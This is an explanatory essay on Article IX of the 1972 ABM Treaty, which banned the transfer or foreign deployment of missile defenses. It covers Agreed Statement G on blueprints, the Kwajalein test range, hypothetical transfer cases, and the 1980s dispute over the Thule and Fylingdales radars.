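# Article IX of the ABM Treaty: the ban on placing missile defenses abroad or transferring them to other states

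## What the ABM Treaty limited and why other countries mattered

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited U.S. and Soviet defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which also produced an Interim Agreement freezing the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. The treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), has sixteen short articles. Article IX barred each side from placing its missile defenses in other countries or transferring them to other governments. This ban stemmed from the treaty's other provisions and from what each side feared from the other's defenses.

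### Why a defense could look like a threat

In the 1960s American planners relied on retaliation to prevent nuclear war. This required what Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967), in the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, called "assured destruction," the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise attack. The danger was a first-strike capability, the ability to destroy the other side's retaliatory forces before it could use them. A nationwide missile defense brings its owner closer to that capability, because the owner could strike first, destroy many enemy missiles on the ground, and rely on its interceptors to stop the few that survived. A rival that saw such a defense being built would want more missiles.

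McNamara put figures on this in secret discussions of a $10 billion American system. If the Soviet Union did not respond to the system, a war that the United States began would kill about 70 million Soviet citizens and 15 million Americans. McNamara expected Soviet leaders to find that intolerable and add forces until American deaths would again be about 80 million. The United States would then have to enlarge both its defense and its offense, and the cycle would continue for two decades. In his 1967 speech he called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". The Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records his warning that a heavy American defense would push the Soviets to "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage". The same speech announced a smaller American system aimed at China, so McNamara objected to large defenses against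 a superpower, not to all defenses.

Some evidence supported the theory. The Soviet Union had begun to build a defense around Moscow, which helped persuade the United States to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. But the argument depends on offense staying cheaper than defense, and advocates of missile defense, especially in the 1980s, thought new technology would make defense cheaper. Events after 1972 don't show whether the theory was right. Warhead numbers kept rising because the Interim Agreement did not limit multiple warheads, and nobody can know how the arms race would have gone without the treaty.

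According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, Soviet leaders in 1967 rejected an American proposal for strict limits on defenses and wanted the talks to cover offensive weapons as well. By 1971 the positions had reversed, with the Soviet side wanting a treaty on defenses alone and the Americans insisting on at least a start on limiting offensive weapons. The two agreements signed in Moscow were the compromise.

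### What the two sides gave up

In an ABM system of 1972, radars detected and tracked incoming warheads, computers used the tracks to calculate where to intercept each one, and launchers fired interceptor missiles. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so they did not need to hit their targets directly. The American system under construction near Grand Forks, North Dakota, had one large radar for long-range tracking and a second to manage the battle nearby. It had long-range interceptors to reach warheads in space and short-range ones for any that entered the atmosphere.

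Article II defined an ABM system by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in ...", and named interceptors, launchers and radars as the parts that such systems "currently" had. The State Department (1972), explaining the treaty to Nixon article by article, read this definition as also barring either side from deploying new kinds of devices that did the work of an interceptor or a radar. Parts under construction, under repair or in storage counted as well. The word "strategic" left out defenses against shorter-range missiles, known as theater missile defenses, unless they could also stop long-range missiles.

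In Article I, the treaty's central promise, each side agreed not to defend its whole territory, build "a base" for such a defense, or defend a single region except as Article III allowed. Article III permitted two sites, one around the national capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each site had a radius of 150 kilometers and could hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The centers had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that the two sites could not merge into a regional shield. Such a defense could protect very little against the other side's thousands of warheads.

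The Soviet Union had no interest in using its second site to defend a missile field, and the U.S. Congress refused to pay for a second site to defend Washington, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. In a Protocol of July 1974, the two countries cut the limit to one site each and allowed each to switch locations once. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks, which has been inactive since 1976, according to NTI. For most of the treaty's life, Moscow had the only working ABM site in either country.

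Articles V and VI dealt with ways around these numbers. In Article V the parties gave up sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, any of which could have spread beyond the permitted site. They also gave up launchers that fired several interceptors at once or reloaded quickly, since a ceiling of 100 launchers would mean little if each could fire again within minutes. In Article VI each side promised not to give missiles, launchers or radars built for other purposes the ability to counter strategic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". American officials worried most that engineers might upgrade the Soviet Union's thousands of air-defense missiles to hit warheads.

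### Why radars got the most attention

A government could build interceptors in a factory and store them out of sight, but it could not hide the large radars needed to direct a nationwide defense. These radars were several stories high and took years to finish, and reconnaissance satellites could photograph them from the first excavation. This mattered because the treaty provided for no inspections. Under Article XII, each side checked the other with its own satellites and sensors, which the treaty called "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's. Officials reviewing a Soviet case in the 1980s, in a document printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, agreed that the ban on illegal large radars was essential because their construction warned that a party was moving toward a nationwide defense. With several years'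 notice, a rival could add missiles before the defense worked.

The radars that mattered most were a new type, the phased array, which has a fixed face made up of many small elements. By changing the timing of the signals across that face, it can redirect its beam almost instantly and follow many objects at once. Older radars turned mechanically to face each target, and a large attack would have overwhelmed them. American designers switched to phased arrays in the Nike-X program of the 1960s, according to the National Academy of Sciences in *Nuclear Arms Control*.

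Some phased-array radars had peaceful uses, so the negotiators needed a measure of when one was strong enough to worry about. They chose "potential", the average power the radar emits, in watts, multiplied by the area of its antenna in square meters:

potential = mean emitted power (W) × antenna area (m²)

A radar's potential is its average emitted power multiplied by its antenna area, so a radar emitting an average of 10,000 watts through a 300-square-meter antenna has a potential of three million watt-square meters. Potential is a sensible yardstick because, for a radar that must search a given part of the sky in a given time, detection range grows with the fourth root of potential, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the potential.

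*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) includes two lettered interpretations that use this measure, both initialed by the delegation heads with the treaty. In Agreed Statement B, the parties set the potential of the smaller Grand Forks radar at three million. In Agreed Statement F, they promised not to deploy any phased-array radar above that figure, so the limit was the potential of an actual ABM radar. The exceptions were radars at the permitted ABM sites, at test ranges and in the early-warning network, and radars that tracked objects in space or helped verify compliance.

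The last two exceptions were hard to verify. A satellite photograph shows an antenna's size and direction, but the same antenna may be able to track either a satellite or a warhead. In 1983 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from any border. Soviet officials said for years that it was for space tracking, but in 1989 they admitted that it violated the treaty.

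For early-warning radars, the treaty instead restricted location. Both sides needed these radars to detect an attack in time for leaders to respond, but the radars could also help a missile defense. In 1970 the American delegation said that the Soviet early-warning radars known as Hen House had "a significant ABM potential" and that it would object if the Soviet Union put more air-defense missiles around them. Article VI required new early-warning radars to be on the periphery of the national territory and face outward. A radar there detects warheads early but loses them as they pass overhead toward inland targets, when a defense would most need to track them. Radars on the periphery are also the easiest to destroy at the start of a war.

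### How an ally could get around the limits

All of these limits bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. Their allies were free to build any missile defenses they liked, and some of those allies were in useful locations. Missiles flying between the two countries would cross the Arctic, so a radar in Greenland, Britain or Norway could detect a Soviet attack well before one in North America. Extra minutes of tracking help a defense considerably, because interceptors can launch earlier and may get a second shot. Long-range interceptors, which destroyed their targets in space, could also be useful on foreign soil beneath the flight path.

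The State Department told Nixon that Article VI already ruled out new early-warning radars in third countries, since a foreign site is not on the periphery of one's own territory. Existing radars could stay, including American ones in Greenland and Britain. The longest dispute over foreign sites was about whether the United States could replace those radars with much stronger ones.

On a plain reading, Article III also kept a party from stationing interceptors abroad, because it forbade every deployment outside the permitted areas. It did not stop a party from selling them. An ally could have bought 100 launchers, or 1,000, without any counting toward either superpower's limit, and American or Soviet advisers could have helped run them. The benefit to the seller would have depended on the equipment. Short-range interceptors in West Germany would have protected West German cities and the American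 bases there, but not the United States itself. They would still have kept a production line open and crews in training, which would have shortened the time needed to build a national defense later. Technical drawings could have had some of the same effects less visibly, since an ally could have used them to build its own industry.

Article IX banned both deploying missile defenses abroad and transferring them to other states. Article X reinforced the ban by committing both parties not to take on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty, such as a pledge to supply an ally with forbidden equipment. The State Department assured Nixon that no existing American commitment conflicted with the treaty and that the allies had been consulted regularly during the talks. However, the allies were not parties to the treaty and gained no formal say in how the two superpowers interpreted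 Article IX.

### Settling disputes and leaving

Article XIII provided for a Standing Consultative Commission to handle compliance questions, which the parties formally established in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) signed in Geneva on December 21. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, and the commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, or sooner if either commissioner asked. Typically, one side described something its satellites had detected, and the other explained it or changed what it was doing. The commission could also discuss amendments and agree on procedures for dismantling equipment. It could not rule against either government, so every settlement needed the consent of both.

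The United States and the Soviet Union settled some disputes through the Standing Consultative Commission. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed a Soviet air-defense radar operating during ABM tests at the Sary Shagan range in Kazakhstan. The United States raised the issue in the commission, the activity soon stopped, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant. Countries that hosted disputed radars had no seat on the commission.

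The treaty had no end date. Under Article XV, either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its "supreme interests". It had to name those events in its notice. On May 9, 1972, before the treaty was signed, the American delegation said that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for withdrawal. No such agreement came into force in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

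The treaty lasted thirty years, though both sides changed their minds about it several times. Pavel Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, notes that Moscow was mostly on the defensive for the first fifteen years, answering American questions about compliance. Podvig also shows that Russia's support for the treaty was less steady than its later image suggests. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint global defense that would have required changing the treaty.

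| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26, 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the treaty in Moscow |
| October 3, 1972 | The treaty enters into force |
| July 3, 1974 | The two sides sign the Protocol that leaves each with one ABM site |
| 1983 | President Ronald Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop a nationwide missile defense; the United States accuses the Soviet Union of a violation at Krasnoyarsk |
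| 1985 | The Reagan administration adopts a "broad" reading, under which the parties could develop and test defenses based on new physical principles |
| September 1989 | The Soviet Union agrees to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar |
| 1991 | The United States turns to a smaller defense against limited strikes; Mikhail Gorbachev agrees to discuss it; the Soviet Union dissolves |
| 1993 | The Clinton administration returns to the narrow reading; talks begin on where theater defenses end and strategic ones start |
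| September 1997 | The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sign agreements in New York on theater defenses and on succession to the Soviet Union's place in the treaty |
| January 2000 | The United States proposes amendments to allow a limited national defense with a site in Alaska |
| December 13, 2001 | President George W. Bush gives six months' notice of withdrawal |
| June 13, 2002 | The withdrawal takes effect and the treaty ends |

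## What Article IX and Agreed Statement G prohibited

Article IX, a single sentence, prohibited each party from transferring missile defenses to other states or deploying them abroad. Agreed Statement G, one of the lettered interpretations that accompanied the treaty, extended the ban on transfers to certain technical documents. Neither text defines "transfer", "deploy" or "national territory". The treaty defines only the ABM system and its parts, in Article II, so the scope of the other terms has to be inferred from the surrounding articles and from what the two governments told each other in 1972.

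### Transfers to other states

Article IX opens with its purpose, "To assure the viability and effectiveness of this Treaty", but the ban that follows is unconditional, so a government could not have excused the sale of one launcher by showing that it did no harm. The purpose still mattered in doubtful cases, because lawyers read a treaty's words in light of its purpose, a rule that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties put in writing in 1969. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that the limit on defenses "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to the National Security Archive. An ally's defense could restore that incentive if it helped protect the United States or the Soviet Union. Both sides therefore had more reason to be strict about a tracking radar in the far north than about borderline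 equipment that could protect only the ally.

A sale or a gift was plainly a transfer, and a loan or lease probably was too, since the ally would end up holding the equipment. It was less clear whether assistance counted, for example if the United States sent engineers to advise an ally that was designing its own interceptors but handed over no hardware. The two governments had dealt with this problem four years earlier, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In it, the nuclear powers promised not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, and not to assist a non-nuclear country in making them. Article IX does not mention indirect transfers or assistance. The ABM Treaty's preamble mentions the NPT, so the drafters knew of it and probably chose the shorter wording deliberately.

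The earlier NPT already barred both governments from transferring the interceptors' nuclear warheads. Article IX extended the ban to launchers, radars and interceptor missiles without their warheads.

Article IX barred transfers to "other States", a term that does not cover private companies or alliances such as NATO. This gap was small in practice, because an American arms manufacturer needed a government license to export, and equipment given to NATO would have gone to its member states in common. It was also unclear whether "other States" included the Soviet Union when the United States was making the transfer. Read literally, it did, so Article IX barred the sharing of missile defense technology that Reagan offered Moscow in the 1980s. But Agreed Statement G distinguishes "the United States and the USSR" from "other States", which suggests that the negotiators meant third countries. The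 two governments never had to settle the question, because no such transfer took place.

Article IX barred transfers to other states but not from them. An ally could send parts or drawings to the United States without breaching it, although Article III limited what the United States could then deploy.

### Deployment outside national territory

The promise not to deploy abroad mostly repeated Article III, but it closed one gap. Article III described the missile-field site by its 150-kilometer radius and the silos inside it, and did not require the whole circle to lie in the owner's country. Grand Forks Air Force Base is less than 120 kilometers from the Canadian border, so a circle of that size around it includes part of Manitoba. Article III alone would have let the United States put launchers there if Canada agreed, but Article IX prohibited it. Even if the parties had amended Article III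 to allow more sites, they would also have had to change Article IX before placing one of the new sites abroad.

Article VIII tightened the ban by requiring the parties to destroy or dismantle ABM equipment that exceeded the permitted numbers or was outside the permitted areas. The State Department told Nixon that this requirement applied to an American site under construction near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Article IX prevented the United States from shipping the surplus components to an ally instead.

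Article V lists "develop, test, or deploy" as separate activities, so deploying something meant more than building a prototype or testing it. It is less clear whether an unfinished component counted as deployed. Article II counts components that are under construction or mothballed, but a half-built launcher on foreign soil could be a component without yet being deployed. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation while the radar was still years from completion. If Washington had applied the same standard to Article IX, construction abroad would have been enough for a breach.

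The treaty does not define "national territory," probably because the meaning seemed obvious. The term covered Alaska and Hawaii but not an American base in West Germany, because a host country keeps sovereignty over land it leases. The State Department read the same phrase in Article VI that way when it concluded that the parties could put no new early-warning radars in third countries. The two governments also disagreed about what counted as Soviet territory. The United States never recognized the Soviet annexation of Latvia, where the Soviet Union operated one of its Hen House radars. The most awkward case for the United States was a Pacific atoll where it was already testing interceptors.

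### The test range at Kwajalein

In 1972 the United States governed the Marshall Islands, which include Kwajalein Atoll, as part of the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands. It had administered the territory for the United Nations since 1947 as a trustee, without sovereignty. The Army nevertheless kept ABM launchers and radars on Kwajalein and fired interceptors at missiles launched from California.

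Article IV allowed components at "current or additionally agreed test ranges", but it exempted them only from the limits in Article III. Read literally, Article IX still applied to them, because it had no exception for testing. To address this, the American delegation told the Soviet side on April 26, 1972, that the current American ranges were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein, and that the current Soviet one was near Sary Shagan, according to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty*. The Soviet delegation replied on May 5 that the two sides had a common understanding of what test ranges were, and that each could identify the other's existing ranges by its own national means. The reply did not mention Kwajalein, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty three weeks later knowing where the Americans tested, which is good evidence that it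 accepted the range.

The exchange of statements in April and May is a firmer basis for the American position than the wording of Article IX. The argument from the wording is that Article IX bars deployment, and a launcher at a test range is there for testing. But Article III limits only deployment, so the parties would not have needed Article IV to exempt test launchers from it if those launchers had never counted as deployed.

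Each party could have at most 15 ABM launchers across all its test ranges. The Americans also stated that neither side would place ABM components at any new range without prior agreement, and the Soviet delegation answered that the phrase "additionally agreed" was clear enough. The United States therefore could not have opened a second overseas range in Australia, for example, with only Australia's consent. Ordinary radars for range safety and measurement were exempt, and a party could place them outside the ranges.

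In 1986 the Marshall Islands became a separate state in free association with the United States, which kept the use of Kwajalein by agreement. After that, American ABM launchers stood in a foreign country on any reading of "national territory". The United States went on testing there until the treaty ended.

### What the Article II definition left out

Article IX applied only to "ABM systems or their components limited by this Treaty", which made it much narrower than a ban on missile defense cooperation. Under Article II, an interceptor or radar was an ABM component if its owner had built and deployed it for an ABM role, or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". Article IX did not cover anything else, whatever its military value to an ally.

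Air defenses were the largest category of systems that Article IX did not restrict. The State Department told Nixon that the treaty did not restrict air defense, space tracking or intelligence systems as such. The United States was exporting air-defense missiles on a large scale to NATO countries, as was the Soviet Union to its Warsaw Pact allies, Egypt and North Vietnam. Article IX allowed these exports to continue. It also did not cover theater missile defenses, although the treaty does not define "strategic", and the two sides argued over the word's meaning in the 1990s.

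Because the treaty's definition included the phrase "of a type," a single test in an ABM mode would have turned every copy of a missile, launcher, or radar into an ABM component. The American delegation explained on April 7, 1972, what it would regard as such a test. A missile would qualify if it flew against a target on a strategic missile's trajectory, if it flew in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or radar at the same test range, or if it flew to an altitude inconsistent with shooting down aircraft. A radar would qualify if it took measurements of a target on a strategic missile's trajectory during reentry, and a launcher would qualify if it fired an ABM interceptor. If the U.S. Army had fired its Nike Hercules air-defense missile at a target on a strategic trajectory in New Mexico, for example, the Nike Hercules batteries that American soldiers ran in West Germany would have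 become ABM components deployed abroad, without any change to them. The April statement was unilateral, but the risk gave both governments a reason to keep their exported missiles out of ABM tests.

Article IX did not cover early-warning radars, for a different reason. The State Department defined the ABM role of a radar as "including target tracking or missile control, but not early warning". Article VI limited only the warning radars that each party deployed itself, and no article barred a party from selling one to an ally to run as its own. The seller would have had to ensure that the radar could not direct interceptors, but the treaty gave no way to measure that ability.

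No provision mentioned sharing data with allies. Article II did not list computers, although an ABM system of 1972 could not work without them. The State Department's explanation of the treaty allowed other devices as "adjuncts" to an ABM system if they could not take the place of an interceptor, a launcher or a radar. A computer that calculated intercepts fits that description, as does an optical sensor that only helped a radar find its target. The transfer ban probably did not cover either one when delivered by itself.

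Parts of components raised a similar problem. The treaty lists whole interceptors, launchers and radars as components, and Article IX has no rule for parts such as rocket motors or transmitter tubes. A government that shipped every part of a radar separately would obviously have been transferring a radar, but a single part with several uses was a harder case.

It was less clear whether Article IX covered lasers and other future weapons. Under the State Department's reading of Article II, Article IX would have barred the export of any device that could substitute for an interceptor. But Agreed Statement D left "specific limitations" on such devices to future discussion if anyone created them. Only if the Reagan administration's broad reading is right could one argue that these devices were not yet "limited by this Treaty" and that a party could share them with allies until the two sides agreed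 on limits.

### What counted as a blueprint

In Agreed Statement G, the parties understood Article IX to include an obligation not to provide other states with certain "technical descriptions or blueprints." Because the statement uses the word "includes," a government that handed over such drawings would have violated Article IX itself. The State Department tied the statement to the article's ban on transfers. An American contractor who carried drawings to a US-run site, such as Kwajalein, was not providing them to another state.

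The qualifying words narrowed the ban considerably. The forbidden documents were those "specially worked out for the construction of" ABM systems and components. "Specially" excluded drawings made for other purposes, even if they were useful for missile defense, so a design for a transmitter that appeared in both air-defense and ABM radars was probably safe to share. "Construction" excluded documents that described how a system performed or how soldiers operated it. A study of how many warheads a defense would stop contains no instructions for building it. Neither do test results, cost estimates or descriptions of the missiles the defense would face, although all of these would save an ally years of work.

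Statement G covered documents, but much technical knowledge is not written down. An engineer who had spent ten years on the Grand Forks radars could teach an ally's engineers a great deal without bringing a drawing. A detailed lecture might count as a "technical description", since the statement does not require writing, but general training almost certainly would not. A ban on assistance like the NPT's would have covered both, and its absence from Article IX mattered more for knowledge than for hardware.

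In one respect, Agreed Statement G went further than Article IX. The article had no rule for parts of components, but the statement covered blueprints specially worked out for the construction of components, which included a drawing of a rocket motor designed solely for an ABM interceptor. Read literally, the two texts barred the United States from giving another state the drawing but perhaps allowed it to sell the motor. No negotiator can have wanted that result. They probably thought about complete interceptors and complete sets of plans and gave little attention to cases in between.

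The ban on transferring documents was also much harder to verify. Satellites could photograph a launcher on foreign soil but not drawings in a diplomatic bag, so each side relied on espionage, published information and the other's restraint. Each side had some reason not to share its plans, because they would help an enemy defeat its defense.

### The negotiations and the April 1972 statement

The documents that the two governments published in 1972 do not identify the side that proposed Article IX or give the reason for adding blueprints. The talks ran from November 1969 to May 1972, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The Americans made a statement about an article on transfers on April 18, 1972, so the delegations were already considering one more than five weeks before the signing.

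Other countries had come up earlier as possible attackers. In June 1970, according to notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was "limiting ABMs to defense against third country attacks". Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside this. That summer, officials in Washington were debating "NCA or zero", the choice between allowing each side to defend its capital, the seat of its national command authority, and allowing no defense at all. Either limit would have made foreign sites more tempting, because a party allowed few or no launchers at home has more reason to want them in an allied country than one allowed a thousand.

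The wording of Statement G also suggests that the negotiators wanted it because a promise not to transfer "systems or their components" could be read as covering only hardware. An ally with good industry, such as West Germany, might have preferred plans to finished missiles. The phrasing is probably narrow because both countries shared radar and air-defense technology with their allies every day, and a ban on all technical help related to missile defense would have disrupted that work.

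On April 18 the American delegation declared that Article IX set no precedent for a treaty on offensive weapons, whose transfer was "a far more complex issue, which may require a different solution". It did not explain why, but the reasons were well known. Britain's nuclear force consisted of four submarines armed with Polaris missiles bought from the United States under a 1963 agreement. A ban like Article IX on strategic offensive arms would have stopped the United States from supplying more missiles, and a clause like Statement G would have stopped it from supplying technical drawings too. The United States also kept nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe, which the Soviet delegation had been trying to bring under the limits since the start of the talks. No ally had an ABM system or a promise of one, so the ban on defenses raised no comparable difficulty.

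The American statement was unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union. It served to weaken a possible Soviet argument in the next round that the United States had already accepted the principle. None of the Interim Agreement's eight articles banned transfers, and Soviet negotiators then sought a ban in SALT II. The *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), dated November 13, has separate articles on non-circumvention and non-transfer. The treaty signed in 1979, which never entered into force, kept only the promise not to circumvent the limits through other states. A year later the United States agreed to sell Britain the Trident missile as a replacement for Polaris. The superpowers therefore accepted a flat ban on transfers only for missile defenses, which their allies did not have.

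### Six acts under the ban

In a hypothetical case from 1975, the United States is considering six kinds of cooperation with West Germany. The results below follow from the treaty's text and the 1972 statements.

| Act | Result | Rule that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an ABM interceptor | Barred | Transfer of a component |
| Selling an air-defense missile | Allowed for ordinary models, unclear for the most capable | The Article II definition, with Article VI |
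| Handing over drawings for an ABM radar | Barred | Agreed Statement G |
| Sharing warning data | Allowed | No provision covers it |
| Publishing general research | Allowed, but unclear as the detail approaches a design | Agreed Statement G |
| Running an American ABM radar on German soil | Barred | Deployment outside national territory |

The simplest case is an interceptor sold without its nuclear warhead. The sale would be lawful under the NPT but not under Article IX, because the missile itself is the component. Article II covers interceptors "constructed and deployed" for an ABM role or of a type tested in that role, so a new model that the United States built purely for export might fall outside the definition if it was neither deployed nor tested. Few governments would buy an interceptor that had never flown, so this loophole mattered little in practice.

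An ordinary air-defense missile such as the Nike Hercules was outside Article IX as long as the Army kept it out of ABM tests. The status of a fast, high-flying model that could probably hit some strategic warheads, but was untested against them, was doubtful. It was not an ABM interceptor under Article II, because the Army had neither built nor tested it for that role. But Article VI forbade each party to give air-defense missiles the ability to counter strategic ones, so the missile may have violated the treaty before anyone exported it. The negotiators set no numerical limit on that ability comparable to the three million watt-square meters they set for radars.

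Statement G was written to stop the transfer to other states of documents such as the drawings for the Missile Site Radar, the smaller of the two large radars at Grand Forks. Removing the labels from a complete set of drawings would not exempt it. The statement did not cover a textbook account of how a phased array steers its beam, because that is not a plan for constructing anything, or a description of a common electronic part, because that was not specially worked out for missile defense.

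Warning data covers the time and place of a launch and the likely area of impact. West Germany could use it to alert its government and shelter its people, and the United States would transfer no component by sending it. If West Germany had its own ABM system, which the treaty did not forbid, precise tracks of incoming warheads could help aim its interceptors. But data is neither a system nor a component, so an objection to sharing it would have to rely on the purpose of the treaty, or on Article VI if the American radar had gained the ability to direct interceptors.

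Publishing an article in a physics journal makes it available to every state, so it does "provide" information to West Germany in the ordinary sense. General research is allowed because it has not been specially worked out for construction. If a laboratory published full manufacturing plans for an interceptor, their public availability would hardly be a defense. Some papers on guidance or radar signal processing fall between these cases because a skilled team could turn them into a design with a few more years of work. Neither Article IX nor Statement G specifies how close to a design a published paper may come.

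An American ABM radar in Bavaria would have violated Article IX even if American soldiers ran it and shared nothing with the host country, because the article banned deployment abroad whether or not anything was transferred. Changing the radar's stated mission to early warning would not have made it legal, since Article VI also barred new warning radars abroad. However, the treaty had no express rule on replacing a warning radar that was already on an ally's territory in 1972 with a much more powerful one.

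## The radars at Thule and Fylingdales, 1983 to 1990

In 1983 the United States began work on replacing two old warning radars with phased arrays, one at Thule Air Base in northwestern Greenland, a Danish territory, and the other at Fylingdales Moor in the north of England. Soviet officials said the new radars violated the treaty, while American officials called them upgrades of stations that the treaty had allowed to stay. The dispute lasted until 1990, and for most of that time Soviet diplomats linked it to the American complaint about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which was a much clearer breach.

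### The old radars and their replacements

Thule and Fylingdales belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of three American stations for detecting Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The third was at Clear, Alaska. Thule's largest antennas were four fixed grids, each 400 feet wide, in service since 1960. Fylingdales used dishes that turned to follow a target. Neither Thule nor Fylingdales had a phased array when the treaty was signed in 1972.

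In July 1983 the U.S. Air Force gave the electronics company Raytheon a contract to build a large phased-array radar at Thule. Raytheon built it on an unused radar platform already there. The new radar was ten stories high, cost about $100 million and went into service on June 24, 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos* (1987). It could detect missiles 3,200 miles away, 200 miles farther than the old radar, and its two faces covered 240 degrees instead of 200. Each shift needed 13 people instead of 26. The base commander, Colonel James Knapp, told the newspaper that the radar would perform "exactly the same mission as the old radar".

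The Fylingdales project ran several years behind Thule. Raytheon received the contract in the fall of 1988, and construction began in mid-1989 on a new building close to the old antennas. The British radar was to have three faces and cover every direction. The Thule radar was built and began operating during the worst years of the quarrel, when the new Fylingdales radar was still only a plan.

### The Soviet case

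Soviet representatives first objected in the Standing Consultative Commission in the fall of 1983, a few months after the Thule contract and just after the Americans had raised Krasnoyarsk there. They made their objection public in 1985. The *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988), issued on September 1 after a week of talks in Geneva, contains a full version of it.

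Thule's potential was "considerably in excess" of three million, so the radar needed one of the treaty's exceptions. The Americans said that it was for warning, but Greenland was not on the perimeter of the United States. By this reasoning, the radar was illegal, and so was the similar one being built at Fylingdales. The argument was hard to answer because it accepted everything the Americans had said about the radar's purpose.

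Soviet officials also made a broader but weaker charge. Since 1975 they had complained about PAVE PAWS, a family of American phased-array warning radars, several of them on American soil. They argued that these radars were powerful enough for ABM work and, together with the large radar at Grand Forks, could become the base for a national defense, which Article I forbade. They quoted American contractors' testimony to Congress as evidence that the radars had features that would allow such an upgrade. American officials answered that the testimony had been taken out of context. The PAVE PAWS radars in the United States stood on the periphery and faced outward, as Article VI required, so the charge rested on suspicion about what the Americans might do with them later.

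### How far Thule exceeded three million

The dimensions that the Air Force gave reporters are enough to check the Soviet claim about potential. Each of Thule's two faces was 84 feet square, or 25.6 meters on a side, which makes an area of about 655 square meters. At that size, a face exceeds the limit once its average power passes about 4,600 watts:

3,000,000 W·m² ÷ 655 m² ≈ 4,600 W

A face had 2,650 electronic elements, so less than two watts from each would have been enough.

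The real power was far higher. The PAVE PAWS radars, which were close relatives of Thule's, averaged roughly 145,000 watts per face from about 1,800 transmitting elements, or some 80 watts each. If Thule's elements worked at the same rate, a face there averaged about 215,000 watts:

215,000 W × 655 m² ≈ 140 million W·m²

If the elements filled only a circle 84 feet across, the area would fall to about 515 square meters and the potential to about 110 million. Either figure is around forty times the limit. The power is the least certain number, since it comes from a sister radar, but the true power would have to be less than a thirtieth of that estimate to bring Thule under three million. By the fourth-root rule, a radar at forty times the limit can detect targets about two and a half times as far away as one at the limit, if both search the same sky at the same speed.

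The Soviet officials were right about the number, but it supported their case less than they suggested. The old radars that the Air Force was tearing down very probably had a larger potential, the product of power and area, than the new one. A grid 400 feet wide has many times the area of an 84-foot face, and the old transmitters were powerful too. The limit in Agreed Statement F had never applied to the old radars because they were not phased arrays. The Soviet Union had more reason to worry about the new radar's ability to follow many warheads at once, which potential does not measure.

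American officials did not dispute the figure. In August 1988 Reagan approved secret instructions, the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, for the delegation to the Geneva review. The delegates were to say that the Soviet concern about potential was "not relevant", because the treaty let legitimate warning radars exceed a potential of three million. That is a fair reading of Statement F, which exempts the radars that Article VI allows. Thule's potential therefore showed only that the radar needed an exemption, and the dispute was over whether Article VI gave it one.

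### Why Article IX stayed in the background

Article IX seems the obvious objection to Thule, an American military radar on foreign soil. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Updating radars violates treaty* (1986), Stephen Schwartz, a nuclear policy analyst at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued that the Thule radar would violate Article VI because Greenland was not the edge of American territory "even by the furthest stretch of the imagination". He also argued that the new radars would break the treaty's ban on ABM components abroad, since both superpowers regarded phased-array radars as possible ABM components.

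The word "possible" weakens the argument, because Article II classified a radar by its role and testing, and early warning was not an ABM role. Statement F also presupposes that a large phased array may be a warning or space-tracking radar, so the technology alone could not make Thule an ABM component. Thule would have become one if the United States had used a radar of the same type in an interceptor test, but nobody produced evidence that it had.

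The Article VI charge also conflicted with the Article IX charge, because the first required Thule to be a warning radar and the second required it to be an ABM radar. Soviet officials could have argued the two in the alternative, but they had another reason for caution. The Soviet Union was building several large phased-array radars around its own borders, and if capability alone made a radar an ABM component, each of those would have been a component outside the permitted area at Moscow, in breach of Article III.

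American officials sometimes came close to applying a capability test when accusing the Soviet Union. In a compliance report of March 1987, in the files of the Reagan Library (1987), they wrote that all large phased-array radars could track many objects accurately and could help to manage an ABM battle, "depending on location and orientation". That condition was the best available argument in defense of the Thule radar, which was more than 3,000 kilometers from Grand Forks and would lose sight of the warheads well before they arrived there.

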